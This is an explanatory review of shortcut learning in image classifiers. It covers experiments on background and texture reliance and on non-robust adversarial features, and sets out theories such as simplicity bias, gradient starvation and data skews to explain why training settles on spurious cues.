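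### Putting objects on other backgrounds

Unlike the camera-trap study, *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) edited its images. It grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad classes, including dog, bird, insect and vehicle, and used software to separate the objects from their backgrounds.

Researchers tested how well networks could classify pictures from the background alone. They trained networks on pictures in which each object was covered with a repeated strip of its surroundings. These networks classified about 40–50% of pictures correctly, both with the object covered and in ordinary pictures, compared with 11% for guessing. A little of this accuracy came from the size of the covered area, which reveals the size of the object. A network trained only on cut-out objects, with no backgrounds to learn from, still classified about 23% of the background-only pictures correctly.

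A network that can use the background might still ignore it when the object is visible. To check, Xiao and colleagues pasted each object onto a background from another picture. In one test set the new background came from the same class, so a bird might appear against another bird's surroundings. In the other it came from a random class. Both sets have the same rough edges from cutting and pasting, so any difference in accuracy must come from the background's class.

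Xiao and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, on the nine classes. It scored 89.9% with same-class backgrounds and 75.6% with random ones. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet scored 82.3% and 76.3% respectively. Across all the networks, the drop was 13–22 percentage points after training on the nine classes and 6–14 after training on ImageNet. The researchers could not explain why the ImageNet networks depended less on backgrounds. Training with finer classes reduced the drop only slightly, and training with more pictures made no noticeable difference.

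They also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. One insect background made the network classify about half of all non-insect objects as insects. Because these backgrounds were chosen to cause failures, the 87.5% doesn't measure how often a network goes wrong in ordinary use.

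In the original pictures, the background seldom caused errors and often helped the network. Xiao and colleagues estimate that about 35% of the pictures needed their background for a correct answer, because the network got the original right but failed when the same object appeared on a random background. This may overstate how often the original background was necessary, since some failures may have come from the new background suggesting a wrong class or from a badly cut outline.

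*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) finds that recognition declines steadily as the background becomes less related in meaning to the object. Its controls place objects on plain black, plain white or random noise to separate the information in the object from the effect of an unsuitable scene.

People use context too, especially when an object is blurred, and networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on random backgrounds did worse on ordinary pictures. Up to 2020, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at classifying images from the background alone, but they lost less accuracy when the background changed, so better object recognition was making them harder to mislead.

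### A cat with an elephant's skin

Even with the background removed, a network could recognise an object by its shape or by surface patterns such as fur or skin. Many researchers had assumed that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether they mostly recognise surface patterns instead.

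Researchers already had reason to suspect that networks relied on texture. A type of network called BagNet classifies a picture by adding up evidence from small patches, without using how they fit together. The right class was among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures with patches of 9 by 9 pixels and 86.4% with patches of 33 by 33, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A network could therefore do well on ImageNet without recognising whole shapes, though this doesn't show that ordinary networks work that way.

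Geirhos and colleagues built images that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 texture images, such as a close-up of elephant skin. For objects without a distinctive surface, they used pictures of many such objects together, so the "bottle texture" showed many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four test networks classified correctly, because a texture that a network could not recognise would be no use in a test against shape.

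The researchers then combined the pictures using style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. This produced 1,280 images, including one of a cat with an elephant's skin. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. They were told there was no right or wrong answer. The networks classified the same images, and the researchers converted the networks' answers to the same 16 categories.

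Many of the images were hard for both people and networks, and the score counts only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Among those answers, people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

To test whether the networks' design or their training data was the cause, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This kept the overall shapes but made the surface patterns useless for predicting the label. As a check, they trained the BagNet with 9-pixel patches on the new pictures, and its score fell from 70.0% to 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79.0% and chose the shape in 81% of the conflicting images, up from 22%.

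The same architecture can therefore learn to use shape when texture stops working. Texture is less clearly an unintended cue than a background such as a cow's pasture, because an elephant's skin is part of the elephant and stays with it on a beach. A network that depends on skin texture is using a real property of the animal, but it gives that property more weight than people do and may fail when the surface looks different.

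### Removing one feature at a time

The texture result became one of the best-known claims about image classifiers. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute it, and make three objections to the design of the experiment:

- The texture images also contained colour and small pieces of shape, so an answer that matched the "texture" might have come from either.
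- Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object. A network that adds up evidence from the whole picture therefore received far more of it for the texture than for the shape.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Geirhos and colleagues ran two control experiments relevant to these points. In the first, they cut texture images to the outline of an object and left the rest white, so that the texture no longer filled the background. The networks then favoured texture less, as expected if the objection about the background is right, although Geirhos and colleagues found these images harder to interpret. In the second, they told people to ignore the shape and click on the texture. People still often chose the shape, so their preference for shape is probably not just a response to vague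 instructions. But they were clicking on the same icons, so this control cannot rule out the objection about outlines.

Burgert and colleagues also argue that testing a network on images where two features conflict doesn't measure how much it depends on either one. The network may follow the more conspicuous feature in such images, yet lose little accuracy if that feature disappears. The researchers therefore weakened one feature at a time and measured the remaining accuracy.

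The researchers chose 50 ImageNet pictures for each of 16 categories. They cut pictures into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, and used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but leaves strong edges, and removed colour by converting pictures to grey. Twenty people took part, choosing from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

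| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

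The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy with reduced texture, but only 28% after the fine shuffling. Shuffling preserves the texture within each piece, so it should hardly have affected a network that used only texture. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the texture claim.

Modern training, which alters the pictures in more varied ways and runs longer, raised the same architecture's score from 28% to 62%. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, reached 65%, and CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions, came closest to people at 76%. EfficientNet, also a newer network, scored only 24%, so training probably doesn't fully explain the differences.

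The table doesn't compare texture and local shape on equal terms. When Burgert and colleagues measured their filters on 800 images, the texture filter left about 52% of the texture, whereas the 6-by-6 shuffling left only about 18% of the shape. The network may have stayed accurate under the texture filter partly because half the texture remained. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to the missing shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also chose most of the pictures because a ResNet-50 classified them confidently, so the results may not hold for harder ones.

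The dispute is partly about where texture ends and shape begins. Geirhos and colleagues counted a crowd of bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would call the contour of a small part "local shape". A network that recognised an elephant by the creases in its skin could count as evidence for either side.

The evidence still shows that the networks of 2018 mostly followed texture when it conflicted with shape in repainted images, while people did not. In the newer experiment, reducing texture lowered the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by about 20% and people's by about 2%. But the evidence does not support the idea that convolutional networks are texture detectors by nature. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves attributed the bias to the training data. According to Burgert and colleagues, *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural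 Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) later traced it mainly to the training objective and to how researchers alter the training pictures.

Burgert and colleagues also trained the same ResNet-50 architecture on other kinds of images and found that it depended more on colour in several medical datasets and more on texture in aerial and satellite pictures. Fields and residential areas look like textures from above, so the builders of an aerial or satellite classifier may want it to rely on texture.

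### Patterns that people cannot see

Backgrounds and textures are visible, so someone who suspects them can edit them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues at MIT argued that networks also use patterns that no person would notice. Their argument grew out of adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to see but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Many researchers regarded these as malfunctions caused by quirks of the network or too little training data. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the tiny changes alter patterns that really do help to predict the label.

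They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that for some positive ρ

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over all images. It is robustly useful if it still helps after an adversary has made the most damaging change δ from a permitted set, such as all changes too small to see:

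E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose a feature averages 0.5 in the direction of the correct label, and an invisible change to the image can shift it by 0.8 in the opposite direction. The feature helps classify ordinary images, but in the worst case its average falls to −0.3, which points to the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature useful but non-robust. Ordinary training doesn't penalise a feature for being fragile. In their words, a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature".

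To test whether such features exist, they built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They first trained a network normally on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Given a picture of a dog, they picked another class, such as cat, and changed the pixels very slightly until the network classified the picture as a cat. They then labelled the altered picture "cat", although it still looked like a dog. After doing this for the whole training set, they trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

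The experiment had two versions. In one, each picture was given a new class at random, so the visible animal carried almost no information about the label. In the other, all the pictures in a class were relabelled as one particular other class. If all dogs were relabelled as "cats", a network that learned from the visible animal would misclassify the dogs in the test set as cats. The experiment was repeated on a restricted version of ImageNet.

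| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary restricted ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, each class relabelled as one other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new network's 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is well above the 10% expected from guessing, even though the visible content of every training picture pointed to a wrong answer. The invisible changes must have contained information about what cats in ordinary photographs have in common.

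Ilyas and colleagues also tried the opposite, building pictures that contained mainly the features used by a network trained to withstand small changes. A network trained in the ordinary way on these pictures classified normal photographs well and was harder to fool. Fragility therefore depends on the patterns in the training pictures as well as on the network and the training procedure.

The invisible patterns make it harder to say what is wrong with a cue, because they still predict the label in new pictures from the same source. Ye and colleagues' definition requires a spurious attribute to be non-predictive, so it would not cover them. The patterns are unintended only because they are not what people meant by "cat".

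The finding also limits what people can learn by inspecting a network. Researchers could make sense of a highlighted copyright tag because people recognise such tags. But Ilyas and colleagues argue that if a network depends on patterns that mean nothing to people, an explanation cannot be both easy to understand and faithful to the network.

The experiment doesn't show what the patterns are. The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so some of the patterns could be traces of how people gathered or processed the images, like those that let a network identify which dataset a picture came from. Others could be fine details of real cats that people don't see. Telling the two apart would require at least a test on pictures from other sources.

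### Bugs as well as features

The online journal Distill published several responses in August 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the tiny changes also contained faint traces of ordinary, robust features, and that the new network had learned from those. He found that these traces could explain at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy in the version with random labels, a sizeable share that still leaves most of the accuracy unexplained. The objection seems weaker for the version with fixed relabelling, where the robust features that dominate each picture point to the wrong class.

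*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) offers a different explanation. Wallace trained a network on unaltered pictures that were all mislabelled, and it still classified ordinary test pictures better than chance. He concluded that the original experiment is a special case of learning from another model's errors. A dog that a network mistakes for a cat may well look slightly more like a cat than other dogs do, so the errors carry information about the classes.

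This is probably the most serious challenge to the experiment as evidence for invisible features, because it shows that a training set can look entirely wrong and still teach the right classes without any invisible change. But it doesn't show that the invisible changes carry no useful information, and Ilyas and colleagues have some separate evidence that they do. They trained five architectures on the relabelled pictures, and those that learned most were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network, as one would expect if the networks shared the same fragile features.

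Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, questioned how far the theory extends. He constructed adversarial examples that exploit a flaw in one classifier rather than any pattern in the data. They do not fool other networks, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and say their results show that useful invisible features cause some adversarial examples but do not rule out other causes.

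*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) confirms that a network trained on the mislabelled-looking pictures does well on normal test images, but it separates "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights, from patterns that predict the label. An invisible change that fools a classifier is therefore evidence of a learned hidden cue only if the altered pattern also helps to predict the label in ordinary photographs.

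## Why training settles on the cue

In the cow and camel example, training settled on the rule based on the ground because it made fewer training errors than the rule based on the animal. But networks also come to depend on the background in many real tasks where an object's shape determines the label almost perfectly, so a rule based on shape would make no more errors than one based on the background. Training error therefore can't be the whole explanation, and since 2020 several groups have looked for the reason in how gradient descent learns.

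### A worked example

Logistic regression, which the husky experiment used, outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose it has two inputs, a core feature and a cue. The core feature is +1 or −1 and always agrees with the label. The cue is +3 or −3, and its sign agrees with the label in 95% of the training examples. A model that used only the core feature would never be wrong. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) analyses the general form of this example.

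Call the label y, the inputs x₁ (core) and x₂ (cue), and their weights w₁ and w₂. The margin of an example is

m = y(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

and the answer is right when m is positive. The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Each step of gradient descent moves a weight in proportion to the average of s · y · x, where s = 1/(1 + eᵐ) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Examples that the model already gets right with confidence therefore have little effect on the weights.

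Training starts with both weights at zero, so s is ½ for every example, and the first step moves each weight in proportion to the average of y · x. This average is 1 for the core feature and 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3 = 2.7 for the cue. Multiplying each average by the size of its input gives the relative contributions to the decision, which are 1 for the core feature and 2.7 × 3 = 8.1 for the cue. In a conflicting example the two contributions have opposite signs, and the total is 1 − 8.1 = −7.1. After one step, the model is therefore right on 95% of the data and wrong on every conflicting example.

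Later steps correct this slowly. With a learning rate of 1, the first step gives the core feature a weight of 0.5 and the cue a weight of 1.35. Now s is about 0.01 for an example in which the cue agrees with the label and about 0.97 for one in which it conflicts. But conflicting examples make up only 5% of the data, so the second step lowers the cue's weight by only about 0.12. The model needs about 23 steps to get the conflicting examples right, and even then the cue contributes almost as much as the core feature.

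If training continues indefinitely, the weights keep growing, but their ratio approaches that of the maximum-margin solution. This is the smallest pair of weights, measured by w₁² + w₂², that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. When the data contain conflicting examples, the weights must satisfy both w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1. The smallest such pair is (1, 0), which gives the cue no weight. Without conflicting examples, only the first condition applies, and the smallest pair is (0.1, 0.3).

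| | Weights, core to cue | Contributions, core to cue | Conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one step | 1 to 2.7 | 1 to 8.1 | all wrong |
| In the limit, conflicting examples in the training data | 1 to 0 | 1 to 0 | all right |
| In the limit, none in the training data | 1 to 3 | 1 to 9 | all wrong |

Training approaches the favourable limit slowly. Late in training, the cue's contribution levels off at about 1.5, and the core feature's grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. By this approximation, the ratio of the cue's contribution to the core feature's would take more than five million steps to fall to a tenth. Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version, in which the ratio shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, and shrinks more slowly when the cue is more strongly correlated with the label.

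Deep networks differ from this model in ways that mostly make the problem worse. A network has to build a detector for "cow" out of pixels instead of receiving the core feature as a ready-made number, while the colour of the ground may be easy to detect from the start. Some animals are also much harder to recognise than others, whereas the core feature in the example is equally clear every time. A large network also has enough weights to fit each exception separately, without learning a rule that covers them all.

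### Simplicity bias

One explanation is that gradient descent learns simple rules first and then fails to learn more complicated ones. Researchers had often credited this simplicity bias for the success of neural networks on new data, without defining "simple" precisely. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives a definition and shows that the bias can also do harm. Under this definition, a feature is simpler if a boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. For instance, colour separates most swans from most bears with a single cut between white and dark, but it fails on polar bears. Shape would need a more complicated boundary but would be right nearly every time.

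In their artificial datasets, each example is a list of 50 numbers. The first number is simple, with one class above zero and the other below. Each of the others is a "slab" feature, in which the two classes occupy alternating bands along the number line, so separating them takes several thresholds. Any one of the 50 numbers is enough to predict the label perfectly.

To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled one kind of feature among the test examples, which broke its link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the slab features at once changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence. This remained true with 249 slab features and only one simple feature. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the slab features and reached 100% accuracy, so the slabs were not too hard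 to learn.

In an image version, every picture of one class had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and every picture of the other had a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard networks, including ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy using only the digits, and swapping the photographs had no effect on them. Yet the photographs alone were enough for GoogLeNet, one of the four architectures, to reach 95.4%.

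In these experiments the simple feature was as reliable as the complex ones, so ignoring the complex ones didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues therefore made the simple feature noisy, so it could predict only 95% of the labels, and kept the complex slab features perfect. Fully connected networks still used only the simple feature. They scored about 95% on new examples from the same source, although the same networks scored 100% when the simple feature was absent. The researchers had searched for the best learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. Training still missed a more accurate rule that was available, so average error can't explain why the networks used the simple feature.

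Shah and colleagues propose that the spurious features in real photographs are also simple, but this is a hypothesis, because counting straight pieces to measure simplicity is practical only when someone has built the features. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) similarly point out that the earlier evidence depends on partly artificial data because the field has no general definition of a feature. They offer a rigorous definition for networks with a single hidden layer. Besides being simpler than the photographs, the digits are high-contrast and vary much less than cars do.

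### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias describes what networks learn first, and the factor s in the worked example suggests why they then fail to learn the rest. Once the model gives the right label a probability of 0.99, the example has only a fiftieth of the effect it had at the start. If the cue is enough to reach that point, the core feature in the same picture gets almost no further training. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, called this gradient starvation. In the case they studied, a feature that appeared in every example of a class slowed the learning of another that appeared in only some of them.

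Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned the idea into a definition. Each feature has a strength, s₁ or s₂, and the trained network has a response to it, z₁ or z₂. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the final response to feature 2:

dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

They prove that this happens when the first feature is stronger and learning one feature affects how the network learns the other. The proof covers two classes, two features, and extremely wide networks whose output changes almost linearly with their weights.

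The researchers illustrate the effect with points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents. When the crescents overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both directions. They then moved the crescents apart just far enough for a straight line to separate them. The network learned a boundary close to that line and ignored the vertical direction, even though the line passed very near many of the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods for reducing overfitting did not change this result.

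If starvation is the cause, preventing the network from becoming too confident should help, because every example would then keep affecting the weights. Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on the square of the network's outputs and tested it on separating coloured digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour agreed with the label in 90% of one part of the training data and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test data. The researchers had also flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a network that classified every digit correctly would score 75%.

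| Training | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| With the penalty on outputs | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary, on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

On coloured pictures with the digits removed, the network with the penalty and the ordinary network both scored 9.4%, so both still used colour when it was the only cue. But the ordinary network made its colour-based predictions with very high confidence, while the other network's confidence was low enough for the digit to outweigh the colour when both were present.

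This fits the theory but doesn't establish it. In the training data, colour predicted the label about 85% of the time and the digit about 75%, so relying on colour lowered the average error in any case. The penalty may also work by weakening colour directly, because the network trained with the penalty scored lower on the training data than colour alone would have. The researchers also acknowledge that they tuned every method using the test conditions.

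The same paper illustrates the theory with a thought experiment in which a network trains on a chess book with a red arrow marking the best move in every position. The network can learn chess or learn to follow the arrows, and either gives perfect results on the book. Pezeshki and colleagues consider the arrows themselves harmless. In their view, the problem is that once a network has learned to follow them, nothing in training pushes it to learn chess as well. They add that starvation can be useful when the strongest features also hold in new data, because it stops the network from learning weaker features that might only be noise.

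### Two skews in the data

Simplicity bias and noisy core features explain reliance on a cue only when the core feature is at a disadvantage. Nagarajan and colleagues asked whether a model would use a cue even without that disadvantage. In the tasks they studied, the core feature predicts the label perfectly, a straight boundary is enough to use it, and the cue is less reliable. The worked example is such a task, and its maximum-margin solution ignores the cue. But the maximum-margin classifiers they trained on handwritten digits with an added two-valued cue did depend on the cue. The more strongly the cue correlated with the label in training, the lower the classifiers' accuracy was when the cue was reversed.

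"Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization" traces this reliance on the cue to a "geometric skew". In real data, a classifier needs larger weights to get more examples right by a fixed margin, presumably because a larger sample contains more hard cases. Suppose 950 out of 1,000 animal pictures have the usual background. Separating all 1,000 by the animal alone requires large weights, because some of the animals are hard to tell apart. Separating only the 50 exceptions by the animal requires much smaller weights. The classifier can therefore keep its weights small by using the background for the 950 and just enough of the animal to outweigh the background on the 50. A maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weights that get every example right by the fixed margin, so it depends partly on the background.

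Nagarajan and colleagues put limits on the size of the effect. Let r be the size of the weights needed for the exceptions divided by the size needed for all the data, with the core feature alone in both cases. If the cue is +1 or −1, its weight lies between

1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, the cue's weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the cue then lowers a picture's margin by at least 1.2, so the classifier mislabels a picture that had a margin of 1. If r is 1, the upper limit on the cue's weight is zero and the classifier ignores the cue.

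The same reasoning led them to a failure that few people would look for. They tinted photographs of cats and dogs so that most were bluish and a few greenish, with the tint unrelated to the animal, and then tested a network on greenish pictures only. Its accuracy dropped by at least 20%. They attribute the drop to a correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels, which nobody could see in the pictures.

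The correction in the worked example is slow because of statistical skew, which means that examples with a helpful cue outnumber the others. To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made a balanced dataset with two copies of every image, one where the cue agreed with the label and one where it disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others by ten to one. Copies of existing images add no new hard cases, so the maximum-margin solution stays the same. Networks trained on the unbalanced version were still more vulnerable to changes in the cue, on both digits and small photographs, so repetition alone was enough to increase their reliance on it.

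### How easy a feature is to extract

In the worked example, the cue's size of 3 mattered as much as its reliability. If its size had been 1, the first step would have given contributions of 1 from the intended concept and 0.9 from the cue, and the model would have classified the conflicting examples correctly from the start. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates these two properties into predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability, which is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input.

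In one study, researchers generated data from a core feature that predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and a less reliable cue, and varied how strongly each appeared in the input. Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would make some use of the cue, so the researchers measured how much more a network used it than the ideal classifier did. When the cue was amplified enough, networks relied mainly on it, even though it was less predictive than the core feature. With a cue that was right 85% of the time and an amplification of 64, this excess reliance grew as the researchers added layers.

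In an image version, the colour of a square was the core feature and the colour of a circle was the cue. When the circle was four times as large as the square, a ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle's colour, even when that colour was the worse predictor. This could help explain why backgrounds have so much influence, since they usually cover more of a picture than the object does. Texture may benefit in the same way.

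For photographs, Hermann and colleagues used Waterbirds, which shows birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more reliable, accuracy on pictures where the bird and background conflicted fell much further than it would for an ideal classifier. Enlarging the bird or removing patches or colour from the background raised accuracy. These changes altered how easily a network could extract the background, but not the background's correlation with the label.

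They also report that linear models, which have no nonlinear units between input and output, are "relatively unbiased". The linear model in the worked example depends heavily on the cue, probably because the data and the length of training differ. Neither feature in their data was perfect, so no setting of the weights could classify everything correctly. A fully trained logistic regression then has a definite best solution, and tripling the size of a cue only cuts its weight to a third. Size matters when training has barely begun, or when the data have no conflicting examples and many solutions fit perfectly.

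The theory covers very wide networks with one hidden layer. With the usual ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, sensitivity to a feature depends on its amplification multiplied by the distance from either class's average to the midpoint between the two averages. That distance is about 1.28 for an intended feature with 90% predictivity and about 1.04 for a cue with 85%. An amplification of only about 1.24 would then be enough to make the cue more influential. This figure is a rough guide at best, because the derivation approximates the network's mathematics in several places.

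### Exceptions learned by heart

Only training examples that conflict with the cue discourage a network from relying on it, and a large network can remove that pressure by memorising them. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues make this argument in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). Steinmann and colleagues also write that models with more weights than they need may memorise the pictures without the cue instead of learning the core feature well.

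In the cow and camel example, the ground rule is wrong on 50 training photographs and the animal rule on 70. A network with room to memorise can reach zero training error starting from either rule, but starting with the ground can be easier because it leaves 20 fewer photographs to memorise. This is close to the geometric skew, where the classifier uses small weights to handle the exceptions and relies on the cue for everything else. The training error then doesn't reveal that reliance. A small network that couldn't memorise the exceptions would keep making mistakes on cows in the desert, and those mistakes would keep changing its weights.

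Two of the earlier experiments show signs that networks memorise examples on which the cue fails. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained with a noisy simple feature classified between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples correctly, but only about 95% of new ones. Since they used no other general feature, they must have memorised most of the training examples on which the simple one failed. The ordinary network in the coloured digit experiment scored 91.1% on its training data. No general rule could have scored more than about 85% on that data, so the network must have memorised some of the exceptions.

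Memorisation also means that builders can't tell from a perfect training score which rule a network has learned. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure can produce many networks that have the same held-out accuracy but behave differently when the distribution changes, even if only the random numbers used to start training differ. In the worked example, if the data contain no conflicting examples, the weights (1, 0) and (0.1, 0.3) both classify everything correctly, but the first pair gets every conflicting example right and the second gets every one wrong.

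In logistic regression, gradient descent from zero always ends up near the second pair, so the result is predictable. The simplicity experiments were just as consistent, with every network relying on the simple feature. Random variation probably matters more when two features are about equally available, because a small initial advantage could then decide which one the network learns first.

### Where in the network

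In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tried to find which part of a network is responsible for relying on the cue. They divided four kinds of network into six blocks of layers each and used three tasks: small photographs with a handwritten digit blended into one corner, Waterbirds, and hair colour in celebrity portraits, with gender as the cue. For each task they made clean data, in which the cue carried no information about the label, and skewed data, in which it nearly always matched the label. For the photographs with digits, training a ResNet-18 on skewed rather than clean data raised its error on clean test pictures from 4.3% to 25.3%.

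They then trained pairs of networks side by side. The two networks in each pair shared some blocks, which learned from one kind of data, while the second network's remaining blocks learned from the other kind. Because nothing else about the training changed, this shows how much of the extra error depends on which blocks learned from the skewed data.

The damage came from more than one block. Earlier and middle blocks mostly made the cue easy for later blocks to use, and later blocks mostly lost information about the core feature. The corner digit tended to enter as a cue earlier than gender, which is a more abstract property of a picture.

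Training only the last layer on clean data, and the rest of the network on skewed data, removed between 67% and 88% of the extra error. The earlier blocks must therefore have kept much of the information about the core feature, which is relevant to repairs that retrain only the last layer. But in the corner-digit task, a last layer that learned from skewed data did almost no harm if all the other blocks learned from clean data and could adapt to it, so the blocks' contributions don't simply add up.

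### When the cue becomes reliable

The first steps of training also have a large effect on which cue a network learns. Park, Lee and colleagues varied how often an added texture matched the label early in training (*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, 2026). In a task with four artificial shapes, a small convolutional network trained in the ordinary way got 5.6% of pictures right when the texture conflicted with the shape. When training started with random textures, it got 81.2% of them right, and its accuracy on ordinary test pictures barely changed.

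The benefit was fragile with photographs. Park and colleagues laid textures over images from the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and trained two kinds of network from scratch. They then continued training on pictures in which the texture reliably predicted the label. The table gives results on pictures whose texture conflicted with the label, averaged over both kinds.

| Early match between texture and label | Right answers before further training | Answers by texture before | Right answers after one more epoch | Answers by texture after |
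|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 6.8% | 4.7% | 82.7% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 55.8% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 99.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A single epoch, or pass through the training data, removed most of the advantage. After 48 epochs, every network answered by texture every time. Degrading the images early in training did not help either if the texture still matched the label, so the outcome depended on the cue's reliability rather than on image quality.

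With handwritten digits, some of the advantage survived one epoch of further training. A small convolutional network got 63.3% of conflicting digits right when its early textures had matched the label 25% of the time, but only 3.2% when they had always matched. Gradient starvation may explain why the CIFAR-10 result was different. A network that already recognises digits well makes few errors in the second stage, so it has little to gain from learning the texture, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks were still poor at recognising objects. Park and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their preprint uses small networks and artificial textures.

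They also trained simple classifiers on top of fixed, pretrained networks. When the texture always matched the label, these classifiers got only 11.4% of conflicting CIFAR-10 pictures right. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiment, by contrast, skewed data did little harm when they reached only the last layer. The earlier blocks in that experiment had learned from pictures in which the cue was visible but useless, so they had probably learned to discard it, whereas general-purpose pretraining does not teach a network to discard texture.

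### Where the accounts conflict

The accounts differ on whether a cue has to be simpler than the core feature. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, it always was. But the two skews produce reliance on a cue even when a straight boundary is enough for the core feature, so the cue doesn't have to be simpler. Greater simplicity may still explain why the networks in the simplicity experiments ignored everything except the cue, while the classifiers in the skew experiments gave it too much weight.

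These explanations also differ on the role of the loss. Pezeshki and colleagues attribute starvation to cross-entropy, under which confident examples lose their influence. Hermann and colleagues' theory uses regression and still predicts too much reliance on available features, so cross-entropy is unlikely to be the only cause. Hermann and colleagues also object that "strength" in the starvation theory mixes predictivity with availability, so the theory cannot show which of the two makes a feature dominate. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that shortcut learning may be common to biological and artificial learners, because psychologists and educators describe similar problems. If so, an explanation based on one loss function cannot cover every case.

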